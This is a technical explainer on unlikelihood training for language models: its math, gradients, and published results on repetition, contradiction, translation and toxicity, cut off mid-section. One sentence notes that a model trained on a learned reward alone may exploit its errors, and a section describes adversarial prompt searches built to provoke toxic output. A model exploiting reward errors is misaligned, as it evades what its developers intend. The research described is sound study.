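# Why pushing down rejected samples does not sharpen a language model: unlikelihood training and how it fails

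## What sharpening means and what a rejected sample leaves open

Unlikelihood training fine-tunes a language model on text it should not produce. Ordinary training raises the probability of example text, but unlikelihood training lowers it, with a penalty of −log(1 − p) on each unwanted token to which the model gives probability p. It is one of a group of techniques that learn from bad outputs, which are easy to collect because people and automatic checkers often reject model responses and developers store the rejected ones in datasets. When the rejected responses form a fixed collection and nothing else steers the training, making them less likely tends not to make good answers more likely. The model usually stays about as good as it was or gets worse, sometimes to the point of producing gibberish.

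This kind of training is part of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning on human judgements, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Instruction tuning adjusts the model token by token toward specific text. Preference tuning works on whole responses and, Lambert notes, also shows the model which types of response to avoid.

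### How a language model assigns probability

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It first computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division makes the probabilities sum to one, so when one token loses probability, at least one other token must gain it.

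The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes extremely small, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum, about −1.02 here, is the log-likelihood of the response, and it is closer to zero for more probable responses. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses, and write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so if training lowers the total probability of the responses in a dataset, the difference moves to responses outside it, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) observes.

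Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its logits. A loss function measures how far the model is from what the developer wants, and its gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a small distance the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. With the loss −log π(y|x), each step makes y more probable. With the sign reversed, each step makes y less probable. All responses depend on the same parameters, so a step aimed at one response usually shifts the probabilities of others too.

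The responses for these steps can be offline data, a fixed set collected before training, or on-policy samples, which come from the model as it is at that point in training. A loss on offline data depends only on the responses in the set. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a policy can be optimal for the loss and still be arbitrary on everything outside the data.

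To keep track of such drift, developers often hold on to a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model. In training from human feedback it is often the model that came out of instruction tuning, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook. The usual measure of distance from it is the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

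The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model puts probability on responses that were improbable under the reference model. Many training methods subtract a multiple of it from the reward, partly because a learned reward has errors that a model trained to maximise the reward alone may learn to exploit.

### Sharpening and its target distribution

The term "sharpening" comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, who wanted to explain why some models improve by training on their own outputs without any outside feedback. Such training cannot add information that the model lacks. Their explanation is that models are often better at verifying a response than at generating a good one, so a good response may be within the model's range and still come out rarely. They define sharpening as any process that tilts a base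 model toward responses with a higher self-reward, a score computed from the base model alone. For their theory they use the simplest such score, the model's own log-likelihood:

r_self(y|x) = log π_base(y|x)

A fully sharpened model in this strict sense always returns the base model's most probable response. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, does not always find that response.

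Huang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 responses per prompt and keeping the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried. They then trained the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on responses selected this way. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose 19 per cent above greedy decoding, but on GSM8k, a set of elementary school problems, the gain was about 2 per cent. Log-likelihood was a poor guide where the base model was weak, and it sometimes favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, found the same preference for short answers without reasoning when they used the base model's log-likelihood as the reward in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5 per cent on the Math-500 test at its best checkpoint but fell to 19.6 per cent by the end of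 the run. With a reward for correct answers, the same model finished at 66.9 per cent.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) still use the strict sense, defining the self-reward as the model's own log-probability. Other researchers apply the word to training on outside rewards. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) say sharpening happens when reinforcement learning concentrates probability on solutions that were already readily available. They treat it partly as a drawback, because the model then often solves a narrower range of problems over repeated attempts. The following sections use the word in a wide sense, to mean moving a model's probability toward the better responses among those it can already produce, whether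 the score comes from the model itself, from people or from an automatic checker.

Whatever the source of the score, the same formula describes the distribution that the training aims at:

π*(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

- π_base(y|x) is the probability of the response before training.
- r(x,y) is the reward, the score of response y to prompt x.
- β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the base model. With a large β the target stays close to the base model, and with a small β the reward dominates.
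- Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

The formula multiplies the old probability by a factor, so a response the base model can never produce still has zero probability, however high its reward.

The formula gives the distribution π* that maximises the expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_base). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. The quantity to maximise equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence from π* is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It also shows that maximising the reward with no KL term collapses the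 model into a degenerate distribution.

### One rejected response among four

Suppose a model can give four responses to a prompt: a good one with probability 0.30, a bad one with 0.50, a mediocre one with 0.15 and gibberish with 0.05. Sharpening in the strict sense would make this model worse, because the bad response is the most probable. Improving the model requires a judgement from outside, and a reviewer supplies one by rejecting the bad response but does not rate the other three.

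The rejection shows that the bad response's probability of 0.50 should move to other responses, but not which ones. The natural choice is to rescale the remaining probabilities, which here means doubling each one. But a model that answers every prompt of this kind with gibberish satisfies the rejection equally well, because it also never gives the bad response.

| Distribution | Good | Bad | Mediocre | Gibberish | KL divergence from the base model |
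|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Bad response removed, rest rescaled | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Everything on the good response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Everything on gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) point out in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* that a loss computed only on unwanted examples reaches its optimum as soon as those examples have zero probability. The loss is then the same whether the model puts all its probability on one arbitrary output not marked as unwanted or spreads it in some other way. This holds for the unlikelihood penalty and for training that lowers log π(y) directly. This freedom has practical consequences even when training also raises the log-probability of acceptable tokens elsewhere in the text. In their experiments,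 such training made word repetitions 17 times as frequent on one dataset and 38 times as frequent on another.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that give the rejected outputs zero probability, the rescaled distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. It also keeps the proportions among the remaining responses, so the good response is still twice as probable as the mediocre one. The target formula approaches the same distribution as β shrinks. If the rejected response has reward 0 and every other response has reward 1, then β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.07 for the good, bad, mediocre and gibberish responses. With β = 0.25 the probabilities are 0.59, 0.02, 0.29 and 0.10, and as β shrinks further they approach 0.60, 0, 0.30 and 0.10. Dymetman shows that this convergence occurs with any yes-or-no reward. Without the KL term, infinitely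 many distributions earn the maximum reward, so the preference for rescaling comes entirely from the comparison with the base model.

Rescaling is a modest goal, because it doubles the probability of gibberish that nobody rejected along with that of the good response. Training may also fail to reach the rescaled distribution, since a real model cannot always represent it exactly. Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate distribution produces valid outputs 93 per cent of the time and closely resembles the rescaled model. Another produces them 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output. Once β is small enough, the second candidate scores better on the objective. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) instead trains explicitly toward the rescaled distribution. On a benchmark of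 formal theorem proving, its method outperformed all earlier ones on coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts.

A good sample leaves much less open than a rejected one because it shows which response should gain probability. If the reviewer had supplied the good response as an example to imitate, the loss would be −log π(y|x) for that response. It starts at 1.20, falls to 0.51 when the response's probability reaches 0.60, and becomes infinite if all the probability moves to gibberish. The loss can improve only if the good response becomes more likely. Zhang and colleagues note that a rejected sample is more informative in one respect, because its correct probability is known to be zero, whereas a good example does not come with the probability it ought to have. Pushing a good example's probability all the way to 1 would leave none for other acceptable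 answers.

Training on a rejected sample lowers that response's probability without specifying which other responses should gain it. Where the probability goes depends on the model's starting probabilities and the mechanics of the gradient step. The push continues even after the bad response has become rare, because a fixed dataset keeps supplying the same response and log π(y|x) has no lowest value. Cutting the probability from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the log by as much as cutting it from 0.5 to 0.05. The push can also lower the probability of ordinary words, since they make up most of a bad response. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) contains an early example, in which training a dialogue model against malicious replies left its behaviour on ordinary test conversations unchanged but lowered the probability of almost every word in the malicious replies, even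 though in a reply such as "i shall take my revenge" only the last three words deserved the penalty.

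## The unlikelihood objective and the problem it was built for

The unlikelihood penalty was first designed to reduce repetition. Language models of the late 2010s often repeated the same text over and over when they generated it by greedy decoding. In an example from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), a model continued a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages by listing a few more languages and then writing "Portuguese" dozens of times.

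In continuations of 100 words, 44 per cent of the 4-grams (runs of four consecutive words) in the model's greedy output were duplicates, against 0.6 per cent in human text. The model also repeated words too often when it was only predicting the next word of human-written articles. Its first choice had already appeared among the preceding 128 words 62 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the actual next word. Its first choices also covered only about 11,600 different words, compared with 18,900 in the articles.

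The usual remedies changed decoding, for instance by sampling at random among the more probable words or by blocking any phrase that had already occurred, but left the model's probabilities unchanged. Welleck and colleagues argued that those probabilities were wrong and that ordinary likelihood training was a main cause. Likelihood training raises the probability of the actual next word without ensuring that it ranks first, and greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked word. Likelihood training also uses only human text, so the model is not trained to continue its own imperfect text. Welleck and colleagues allowed that the model's architecture and the nature of human language might also contribute.

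### Penalties on single tokens and on decoded text

Their token-level loss adds a penalty to ordinary training at every position t in a text:

L_t = −log p(x_t) − α Σ_{c ∈ C_t} log(1 − p(c))

- p(·) is the probability the model gives a token at this position.
- x_t is the token that actually comes next, and the first term is the ordinary likelihood loss.
- C_t is the set of tokens to penalise, the negative candidates.
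- α is the weight of the penalty.

The negatives were all the tokens that had already occurred in the passage, except the one that actually came next. After "the cat sat on the", with "mat" as the next word, the negatives are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". This requires no labeling, and a legitimate repeat isn't penalized. Frequent words are penalized more often than rare ones because they have usually occurred already, which suited a model that overused them. The mathematical form of the penalty is older. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, point out that almost the same loss trains classifiers to tell real examples from false ones, and that earlier researchers used it to learn word representations.

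The token-level loss is computed only on human-written passages, but the loops arise in the model's own text. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a version they called sequence-level. The model takes the first 50 tokens of a passage and greedily decodes the next 100. The loss then penalises each decoded token that belongs to an n-gram (a run of n tokens) that has already appeared. Despite its name, this loss is still a sum of −log(1 − p) over individual tokens. Its negatives are on-policy samples. About half of the updates in this stage used the new penalty, and the rest used the loss from the earlier training.

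The main experiment used a 16-layer model and Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. Training with the token-level losses ran for up to 150,000 updates, and the sequence-level stage added only 1,500. The table gives the results on the test set. Beam search is a decoding method that looks for the most probable text by extending several partial texts at once. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 25 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

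| Training | 4-gram repetition, greedy | 4-gram repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | .442 | .523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | .283 | .336 | 26.91 |
| Likelihood, then sequence-level | .137 | .019 | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | .058 | .013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | .006 | – |

The token-level penalty removed about a third of the greedy repetition and made prediction slightly worse. The short sequence-level stage removed much more, and when it followed ordinary training it did not raise perplexity. This suggests that penalising text the model has just written helps. But the two versions also chose their negatives differently, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

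Readers mostly agreed with the automatic measures. Asked to pick the more natural of two continuations of the same passage, crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the likelihood model in 41 of 50 comparisons. The model with only the token-level penalty won 17 of 30, which could be chance. The likelihood model was harder to beat when it used nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of words whose combined probability passes a threshold. Crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model to it in 47 of 80 comparisons, which could also be chance. Language researchers who did not know which model was which preferred the unlikelihood model in 30 of 36. Human-written text still won 46 of 72 comparisons against the unlikelihood model.

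The sequence-level penalty also reduced repetition in GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on a large body of text. Repetition fell from .506 to .042, and perplexity improved from 20.75 to 18.49. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the same articles with the likelihood loss alone left repetition at .460 but lowered perplexity further, to 15.82, so the model trained with the penalty was worse at prediction than the one trained without it.

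Later researchers found the method less reliable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, tested it on a smaller GPT-2. The token-level loss cut 4-gram repetition from 51 to 34 per cent, and the sequence-level stage cut it to 14 per cent, while human text had about 1 per cent. They had to reduce the learning rate tenfold for the sequence-level stage, because at the normal rate the model produced large amounts of ungrammatical repetition, which was worse than the repetition the penalty was meant to remove. They also argued that treating every earlier token as a negative adds noise. Their own loss lowers the scores of recent tokens only relative to the correct next token. It reduced repetition to 0.8 per cent, but raised perplexity on short passages from 26 to 64.

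### Contradictory replies and wrong languages

Repetition is easy to detect automatically. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to contradiction, a fault that depends on meaning. They used a dataset of sentence pairs from conversations, in which the second sentence follows from the first, is compatible with it or contradicts it. They trained a dialogue model with the likelihood loss on the coherent pairs and applied the unlikelihood penalty to every token of the second sentence in about 110,000 contradictory pairs.

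Before this training, the model assigned contradictions a lower perplexity (12.5) than compatible but unrelated sentences (36.7). Li and colleagues attributed this to the many words that a contradiction shares with the sentence it contradicts. After training, the perplexity was 248.9 for contradictions and 39.4 for unrelated sentences. When the test paired a contradiction with an unrelated sentence, the model gave the unrelated one the lower perplexity 78 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent. With a full conversation as context, this share rose less, from about 37 to 70 per cent. Perplexity on ordinary conversations rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

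In one example, the effect of training depended on what the speaker had already said. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said that they do not like running, but lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when they had said that they do. However, these tests score sentences that people wrote in advance, so they do not measure how often the model contradicts itself in its own replies.

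In other experiments, Li and colleagues found that lowering the probability of some words did not always raise the probability of the words they wanted. They penalised words in proportion to how much the model overused them compared with people. At the highest penalty weight, the most frequent words fell from 49 to 40 per cent of the output, which matched human use. But moderately frequent words rose to 34 per cent, above the human share of 30, while the rarest words reached only 7 per cent, below the human share of 10. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4. In a task where the model answers from a Wikipedia passage, a penalty on copying from the passage roughly halved the copying, from .441 to .229, but repetition within the answer increased from .014 to .037.

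Unlikelihood training later succeeded in machine translation. Some multilingual translation models use a tag to identify the target language. They often train only on pairs that include English, and may produce the wrong language when translating between two other languages. Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, made negatives by changing the tag. A Chinese sentence with its English translation is a good example under the English tag and a negative under the German one. They trained the model on both versions at once, applying the likelihood loss to the version with the correct tag and the token-by-token penalty to the version with the false one.

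On the WMT-5 dataset, 500 updates of this kind reduced the share of translations in the wrong language from 62.2 to 2.2 per cent. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 7.6 to 16.7. The comparison model received the same number of extra updates without negatives, so additional training does not explain the gain. On another dataset, OPUS-100, the wrong-language share fell from 93.7 to 14.6 per cent and BLEU rose from 3.9 to 15.0. The gains varied widely between languages, and removing the fault helped most where the model already had the ability to translate better. From Dutch to Arabic, the wrong-language share fell from 84.8 to 12.8 per cent, but BLEU only rose from 0.9 to 1.8, because the model now mostly wrote in Arabic but could still hardly translate into it.

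### The gradients of the two losses

Two common ways to push down an unwanted token are to apply the unlikelihood penalty and to minimise the token's log probability, log p, directly. Researchers who try to make a model forget particular texts call the second method gradient ascent. The two methods differ in their gradients with respect to the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

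Let p be the probability of the unwanted token, z its logit, and p_j and z_j the probability and logit of any other token. Softmax has these derivatives:

∂p/∂z = p(1 − p)  and  ∂p/∂z_j = −p · p_j

The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). Multiplying this by the softmax derivatives gives the gradient of the unlikelihood penalty:

∂[−log(1 − p)]/∂z = p  and  ∂[−log(1 − p)]/∂z_j = −p · p_j/(1 − p)

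The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, so direct minimisation has a different gradient:

∂(log p)/∂z = 1 − p  and  ∂(log p)/∂z_j = −p_j

Welleck and colleagues derive the first pair as part of their combined loss. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) gives the second pair, with each term also multiplied by a weight that depends on the reward. A gradient step moves against these values, so both losses lower the unwanted token's logit and raise all the others. Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's current probability, whether or not that token is a good choice.

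For a single token, the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Multiplying every term of the unlikelihood gradient by (1 − p)/p gives the gradient of log p. The losses differ only in how hard they push:

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push on its logit from −log(1 − p) | Push on its logit from log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
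| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The unlikelihood penalty pushes hardest on an unwanted token when the model gives it a high probability p, and the push fades as p falls. Minimising log p instead pushes weakly when p is high and approaches full strength as p nears zero. A token with probability 0.0001 is already harmless in most uses, but minimising log p pushes it down nearly 10,000 times as hard as the unlikelihood penalty does.

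Likelihood training alongside the penalty changes what happens to the other tokens. Suppose there is one negative with probability q. In the combined loss of Welleck and colleagues, the gradient with respect to the logit of any token j that is neither the negative nor the correct next token is:

p_j · (1 − α q/(1 − q))

As long as this is positive, a step lowers the token's logit, because the likelihood loss lowers it more than the penalty raises it. The sign changes when q exceeds 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, unrelated tokens start to rise once the negative's probability exceeds 0.5. With α = 9, they start to rise at 0.1. A heavier penalty thus raises unrelated tokens in more situations, while a moderate one mainly raises the correct token.

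*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) criticises how the combined loss behaves above the same threshold. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token shrinks as that token becomes more probable, but with the combined loss it grows once the threshold is passed. The push is still in the right direction, so the problem is mainly instability.

With several negatives, an update can also raise the probability of a word it is meant to lower. Jiang and colleagues note that the effect on each negative depends on the others. Suppose α = 1 and two earlier words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and neither is the correct next word. The penalty on the first word raises the second word's logit by more than the second word's own penalty and the likelihood loss together lower it. The net gradient for the second word is −0.2, so a gradient descent step makes it more likely even though it is penalised.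 When every earlier word is a negative, this can happen whenever the model is very confident in one of them.

### Why the penalty does not work on whole responses

A reviewer usually rejects a whole response rather than a particular word. The obvious extension of the unlikelihood penalty would be −log(1 − π(y)). For a response of any length this loss does almost nothing. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5, then:

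π(y) = 0.5^100 ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

The loss is also about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the push on each token's logit is about half that. At ordinary precision, a computer rounds 1 − π(y) to exactly 1 and computes a loss of zero. The response may still be typical of what the model writes, since each of its other responses of that length is just as improbable. Only a response the model has nearly memorised would give a usable signal. For example, 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of 0.37.

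This leaves two practical choices. One is to penalise each token separately, as Welleck, Li and Zan and their colleagues all did. In the example, each token receives a push of 0.5. Tuan and Wang say this approach follows from how language models work, since the model makes a separate prediction at every position. But the penalty falls on every token in the response, including the punctuation and grammar that any good answer needs. Lowering the probability of one token would often be enough, since reducing it from 0.5 to 0.005 makes the whole response a hundred times less probable. A penalty on all the tokens contains no information about which one should be penalised.

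The other choice is to minimise log π(y), which is a sum over tokens, so a long response no longer cancels the training signal. In the example, log π(y) is about −69, and each token again receives a push of 0.5. But the sum penalises good and bad tokens alike, and each token's term has the gradient 1 − p, which does not fade as the token becomes rare. Developers who want to use rejected responses without paired preferred ones must therefore choose between a loss whose gradient fades but which acts on each token in isolation and a loss on the whole response whose gradient does not fade.

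### Likelihood training and narrow negatives

The successful uses of unlikelihood had two things in common. First, they all continued likelihood training on good text, so probability removed from the negatives could move there. The sequence-level stage on Wikitext-103 split its updates about equally between the two losses, the dialogue model trained on coherent pairs, and the translation model trained on correctly tagged sentences. Second, they penalized narrow faults, such as a repeated phrase or an English sentence under a German tag. The English sentence was a negative only because of the wrong tag, and it served as a good example under the correct one. The dialogue and translation negatives were offline data, so unlikelihood can work with a fixed set of bad examples when these two conditions hold.

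Welleck and colleagues tested how much the choice of negatives matters. Instead of repeated n-grams, they penalised a random selection of the tokens the model had just decoded. When they penalised 10 per cent, greedy repetition on the validation set fell from .429 to .253. When they penalised 90 per cent, it was almost unchanged at .434, and the number of different words in the output fell from 10,600 to 5,300. With beam search, penalising 90 per cent still reduced repetition, and they did not explain the difference. They also trained with the likelihood loss in every case, but it did not prevent the damage from broad penalties under greedy decoding.

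Wrong answers to mathematics problems are a harder case because a long solution may contain one mistake among thousands of reasonable tokens. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng et al., 2026) trained models on 50,000 correct solutions from a stronger model and applied the token-level penalty to 50,000 wrong ones. The researchers chose wrong solutions to which the original model assigned especially high probability, hoping to free that probability for correct ones. The table below shows the average share of problems solved in a single attempt on six mathematics benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning.

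| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on randomly chosen solutions | 20.2 | 35.7 |
| Selected correct solutions only | 26.2 | 38.8 |
| Selected correct solutions and penalised wrong ones | 25.6 | 37.0 |

The gain came from a better selection of correct solutions, and the penalty slightly reduced that gain. After further reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 0.6 points higher with the penalty than without it, and the larger model scored the same either way. Mu and colleagues value the penalty mainly because it kept the larger model's output more varied early in that stage. They also had to keep its weight at 0.0001; tripling it lowered the smaller model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 35.4 to 26.7 per cent.

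## Tests of unlikelihood on human preference data

Researchers have also used unlikelihood training to improve models' behavior, for example to make them less offensive or less likely to reveal personal details. It worked well against toxic language but much less well against other faults, and it sometimes made the model less capable. Models trained with a different loss, also called "unlikelihood", produced meaningless text on harder tasks, even though every rejected response was paired with a preferred one.

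### Penalties during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the penalty during pretraining, a model's initial training. Their models had 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They aimed to avoid one of three faults in each case: toxic language, personal information such as names and phone numbers, or Python code that breaks the language's official style guide, PEP8.

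Despite the title, the preferences came from software. A classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, a detector counted pieces of personal information, and a style checker counted violations in each line of code. Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary likelihood training with five methods that use these scores:

- Unlikelihood training applies the likelihood loss to acceptable sentences or lines and the token-level penalty to the bad ones.
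- Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line and learns from all of them. Users then ask the model for text that follows the "good" marker.
- Filtering discards the documents with the worst scores and trains on the rest for longer.
- Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, two methods from reinforcement learning, keep the likelihood loss but give more weight to text with better scores.

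They measured how often each fault appeared in text the models generated freely, then searched for prompts that would provoke it. Another language model, InstructGPT, generated these prompts over ten rounds, using the most successful ones so far as examples. They measured ability with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table shows the results of unlikelihood training on each task.

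| Fault to avoid | Frequency in free text | Response to hostile prompts | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Much lower than with likelihood training | Most robust of the six methods, by a wide margin | Very low accuracy on LAMBADA |
| Personal information | Slightly lower | Least robust of the six | Same LAMBADA accuracy as likelihood training |
| Python style violations | Slightly lower | More robust than likelihood training | Lowest HumanEval scores of the six |

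With the most effective hostile prompt for each model, the average toxicity score of the responses was 0.96 for the likelihood model, 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. The unlikelihood model's advantage also held on a fixed set of difficult prompts, so it did not depend on the search. But the unlikelihood model also had very low accuracy on LAMBADA. A model that predicts text poorly may also be poor at continuing an insult, and the experiment does not show how much of the robustness came from this.

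The loss of ability depended on which fault the model was trained to avoid. Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Among the models trained to avoid toxicity, the unlikelihood model averaged 68.8, compared with 72.1 for likelihood and 71.4 for conditional training. Among those trained to avoid personal information, it averaged 72.9, slightly above the other two, at 72.1 and 72.5. The weight of the penalty cannot explain this difference, because the best weight was 1 in both cases. For Python style the best weight was only 0.01, yet the unlikelihood model had the lowest programming scores.

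Korbak and colleagues do not explain why the method worked so much better on toxicity than on personal information. One possible reason is that offensive sentences reuse many of the same words, while personal information varies much more, so lowering the probability of one phone number does little to prevent the model from writing another. The penalty is also weak on tokens that are already improbable, as the exact digits of a phone number usually are.

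Korbak and colleagues found no significant degeneration with any of the methods. The unlikelihood models repeated words slightly more often within a text than the likelihood models, but their vocabulary was about as varied. This fits the earlier successes, since the models continued to learn from acceptable text with the likelihood loss. Even so, conditional training offered the best overall balance between avoiding faults and preserving ability. It also uses the bad text, but it teaches the model to recognise that text as bad without pushing down any token's probability.

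### Penalising toxic text or leaving it out of the loss

A 124-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They repeated the last four billion tokens of its pretraining but replaced about 5 per cent of the text with Reddit documents that the original developers had excluded as toxic. Many sentences in these documents were harmless, so the researchers used a classifier to label each sentence as not toxic, possibly toxic or definitely toxic.

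One version of the model received the unlikelihood penalty on the definitely toxic sentences and the likelihood loss on everything else. Another version used masking, where the model reads the toxic and possibly toxic sentences as context but the loss ignores its predictions of them. The loss therefore neither rewards nor penalizes producing those sentences. Both versions wrote much less toxic text than a model trained on all the documents with the likelihood loss, and were better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

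The penalty had a side effect on harmless text of the same kind. The table gives each model's perplexity on unseen, non-toxic Reddit documents.

| Training on the Reddit documents | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 18.78 |
| Likelihood loss on harmless sentences only | 17.19 |
| Likelihood loss on all sentences | 17.41 |
| Masking of toxic and possibly toxic sentences | 17.14 |
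| Unlikelihood penalty on definitely toxic sentences | 17.91 |

The damage was modest. The penalised model still predicted Reddit text better than the original model, which had not trained on these documents, and all the retrained models had almost the same perplexity on ordinary pretraining text. But on Reddit text the penalised model did worse than the masked one, even though it had also trained on the possibly toxic sentences with the likelihood loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's style in general. Extending the penalty to the possibly toxic sentences made performance slightly worse, which they attribute to the large amount of normal text it then penalised. In a further test with up to 320 million tokens of toxic text, the larger amounts also helped more with masking than with the penalty.

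The unlikelihood penalty did better when its target was narrow. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and tried to stop it from writing the authors' names. They penalised only the name tokens. Names appeared in 34.3 per cent of answers after ordinary fine-tuning, 4.1 after masking and 1.5 after unlikelihood training. The share of fully correct answers was 28.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.8 after masking and 22.3 after unlikelihood training. The difference between the last two figures is too small to show which method is better on this measure.

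These experiments suggest that much of the penalty's benefit can come from not training the model to produce bad text. That is less useful to a developer who wants to correct a finished model, because if the model already tends to give a bad response, leaving that response out of the loss does not make it less likely.

### Supplying an alternative to each bad token

In *The CRINGE Loss* (2022), Adolphs, Gao and colleagues used unlikelihood training as a baseline for correcting existing dialogue models. Their data included toxic replies, contradictions and unhelpful answers. These negatives show what to avoid but contain no better token to put in its place, so Adolphs and colleagues let the model propose one. At each position in a bad reply, their method samples an alternative from the model's own most probable tokens, leaving out the bad token itself. The loss then compares the two logits:

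L = log(1 + exp(z_bad − z_alt))

Here z_bad is the logit of the token in the bad reply and z_alt is the logit of the alternative. The loss lowers z_bad and raises z_alt by the same amount. If the bad token has probability 0.5 and the alternative 0.3, the push on each logit is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. If the bad token's probability falls to 0.01 and the alternative's stays at 0.3, the push is only about 0.03. The push fades like that of the unlikelihood penalty, but it acts directly on one chosen alternative instead of raising every other token.

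The alternative token is still a guess, and if the model's other likely tokens also lead to a toxic reply, the loss may make one of them more probable. Adolphs and colleagues partly address this by repeating the process. After the first round, the model generates new replies, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and the model trains again on the enlarged dataset. A single round outperformed most of the other methods they tested, and the repeated version gave the best overall results on all three tasks, ahead of unlikelihood training. The repeated version also used new examples, so its advantage does not come from the loss alone.

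### The "unlikelihood" baseline with preference pairs

Preference pairs offer a more reliable alternative, because each rejected response comes with a response that someone judged to be better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, included a baseline that they called unlikelihood and attributed to Welleck and colleagues. It uses a different loss, however:

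L = −log π(y_w|x) + α log π(y_l|x)

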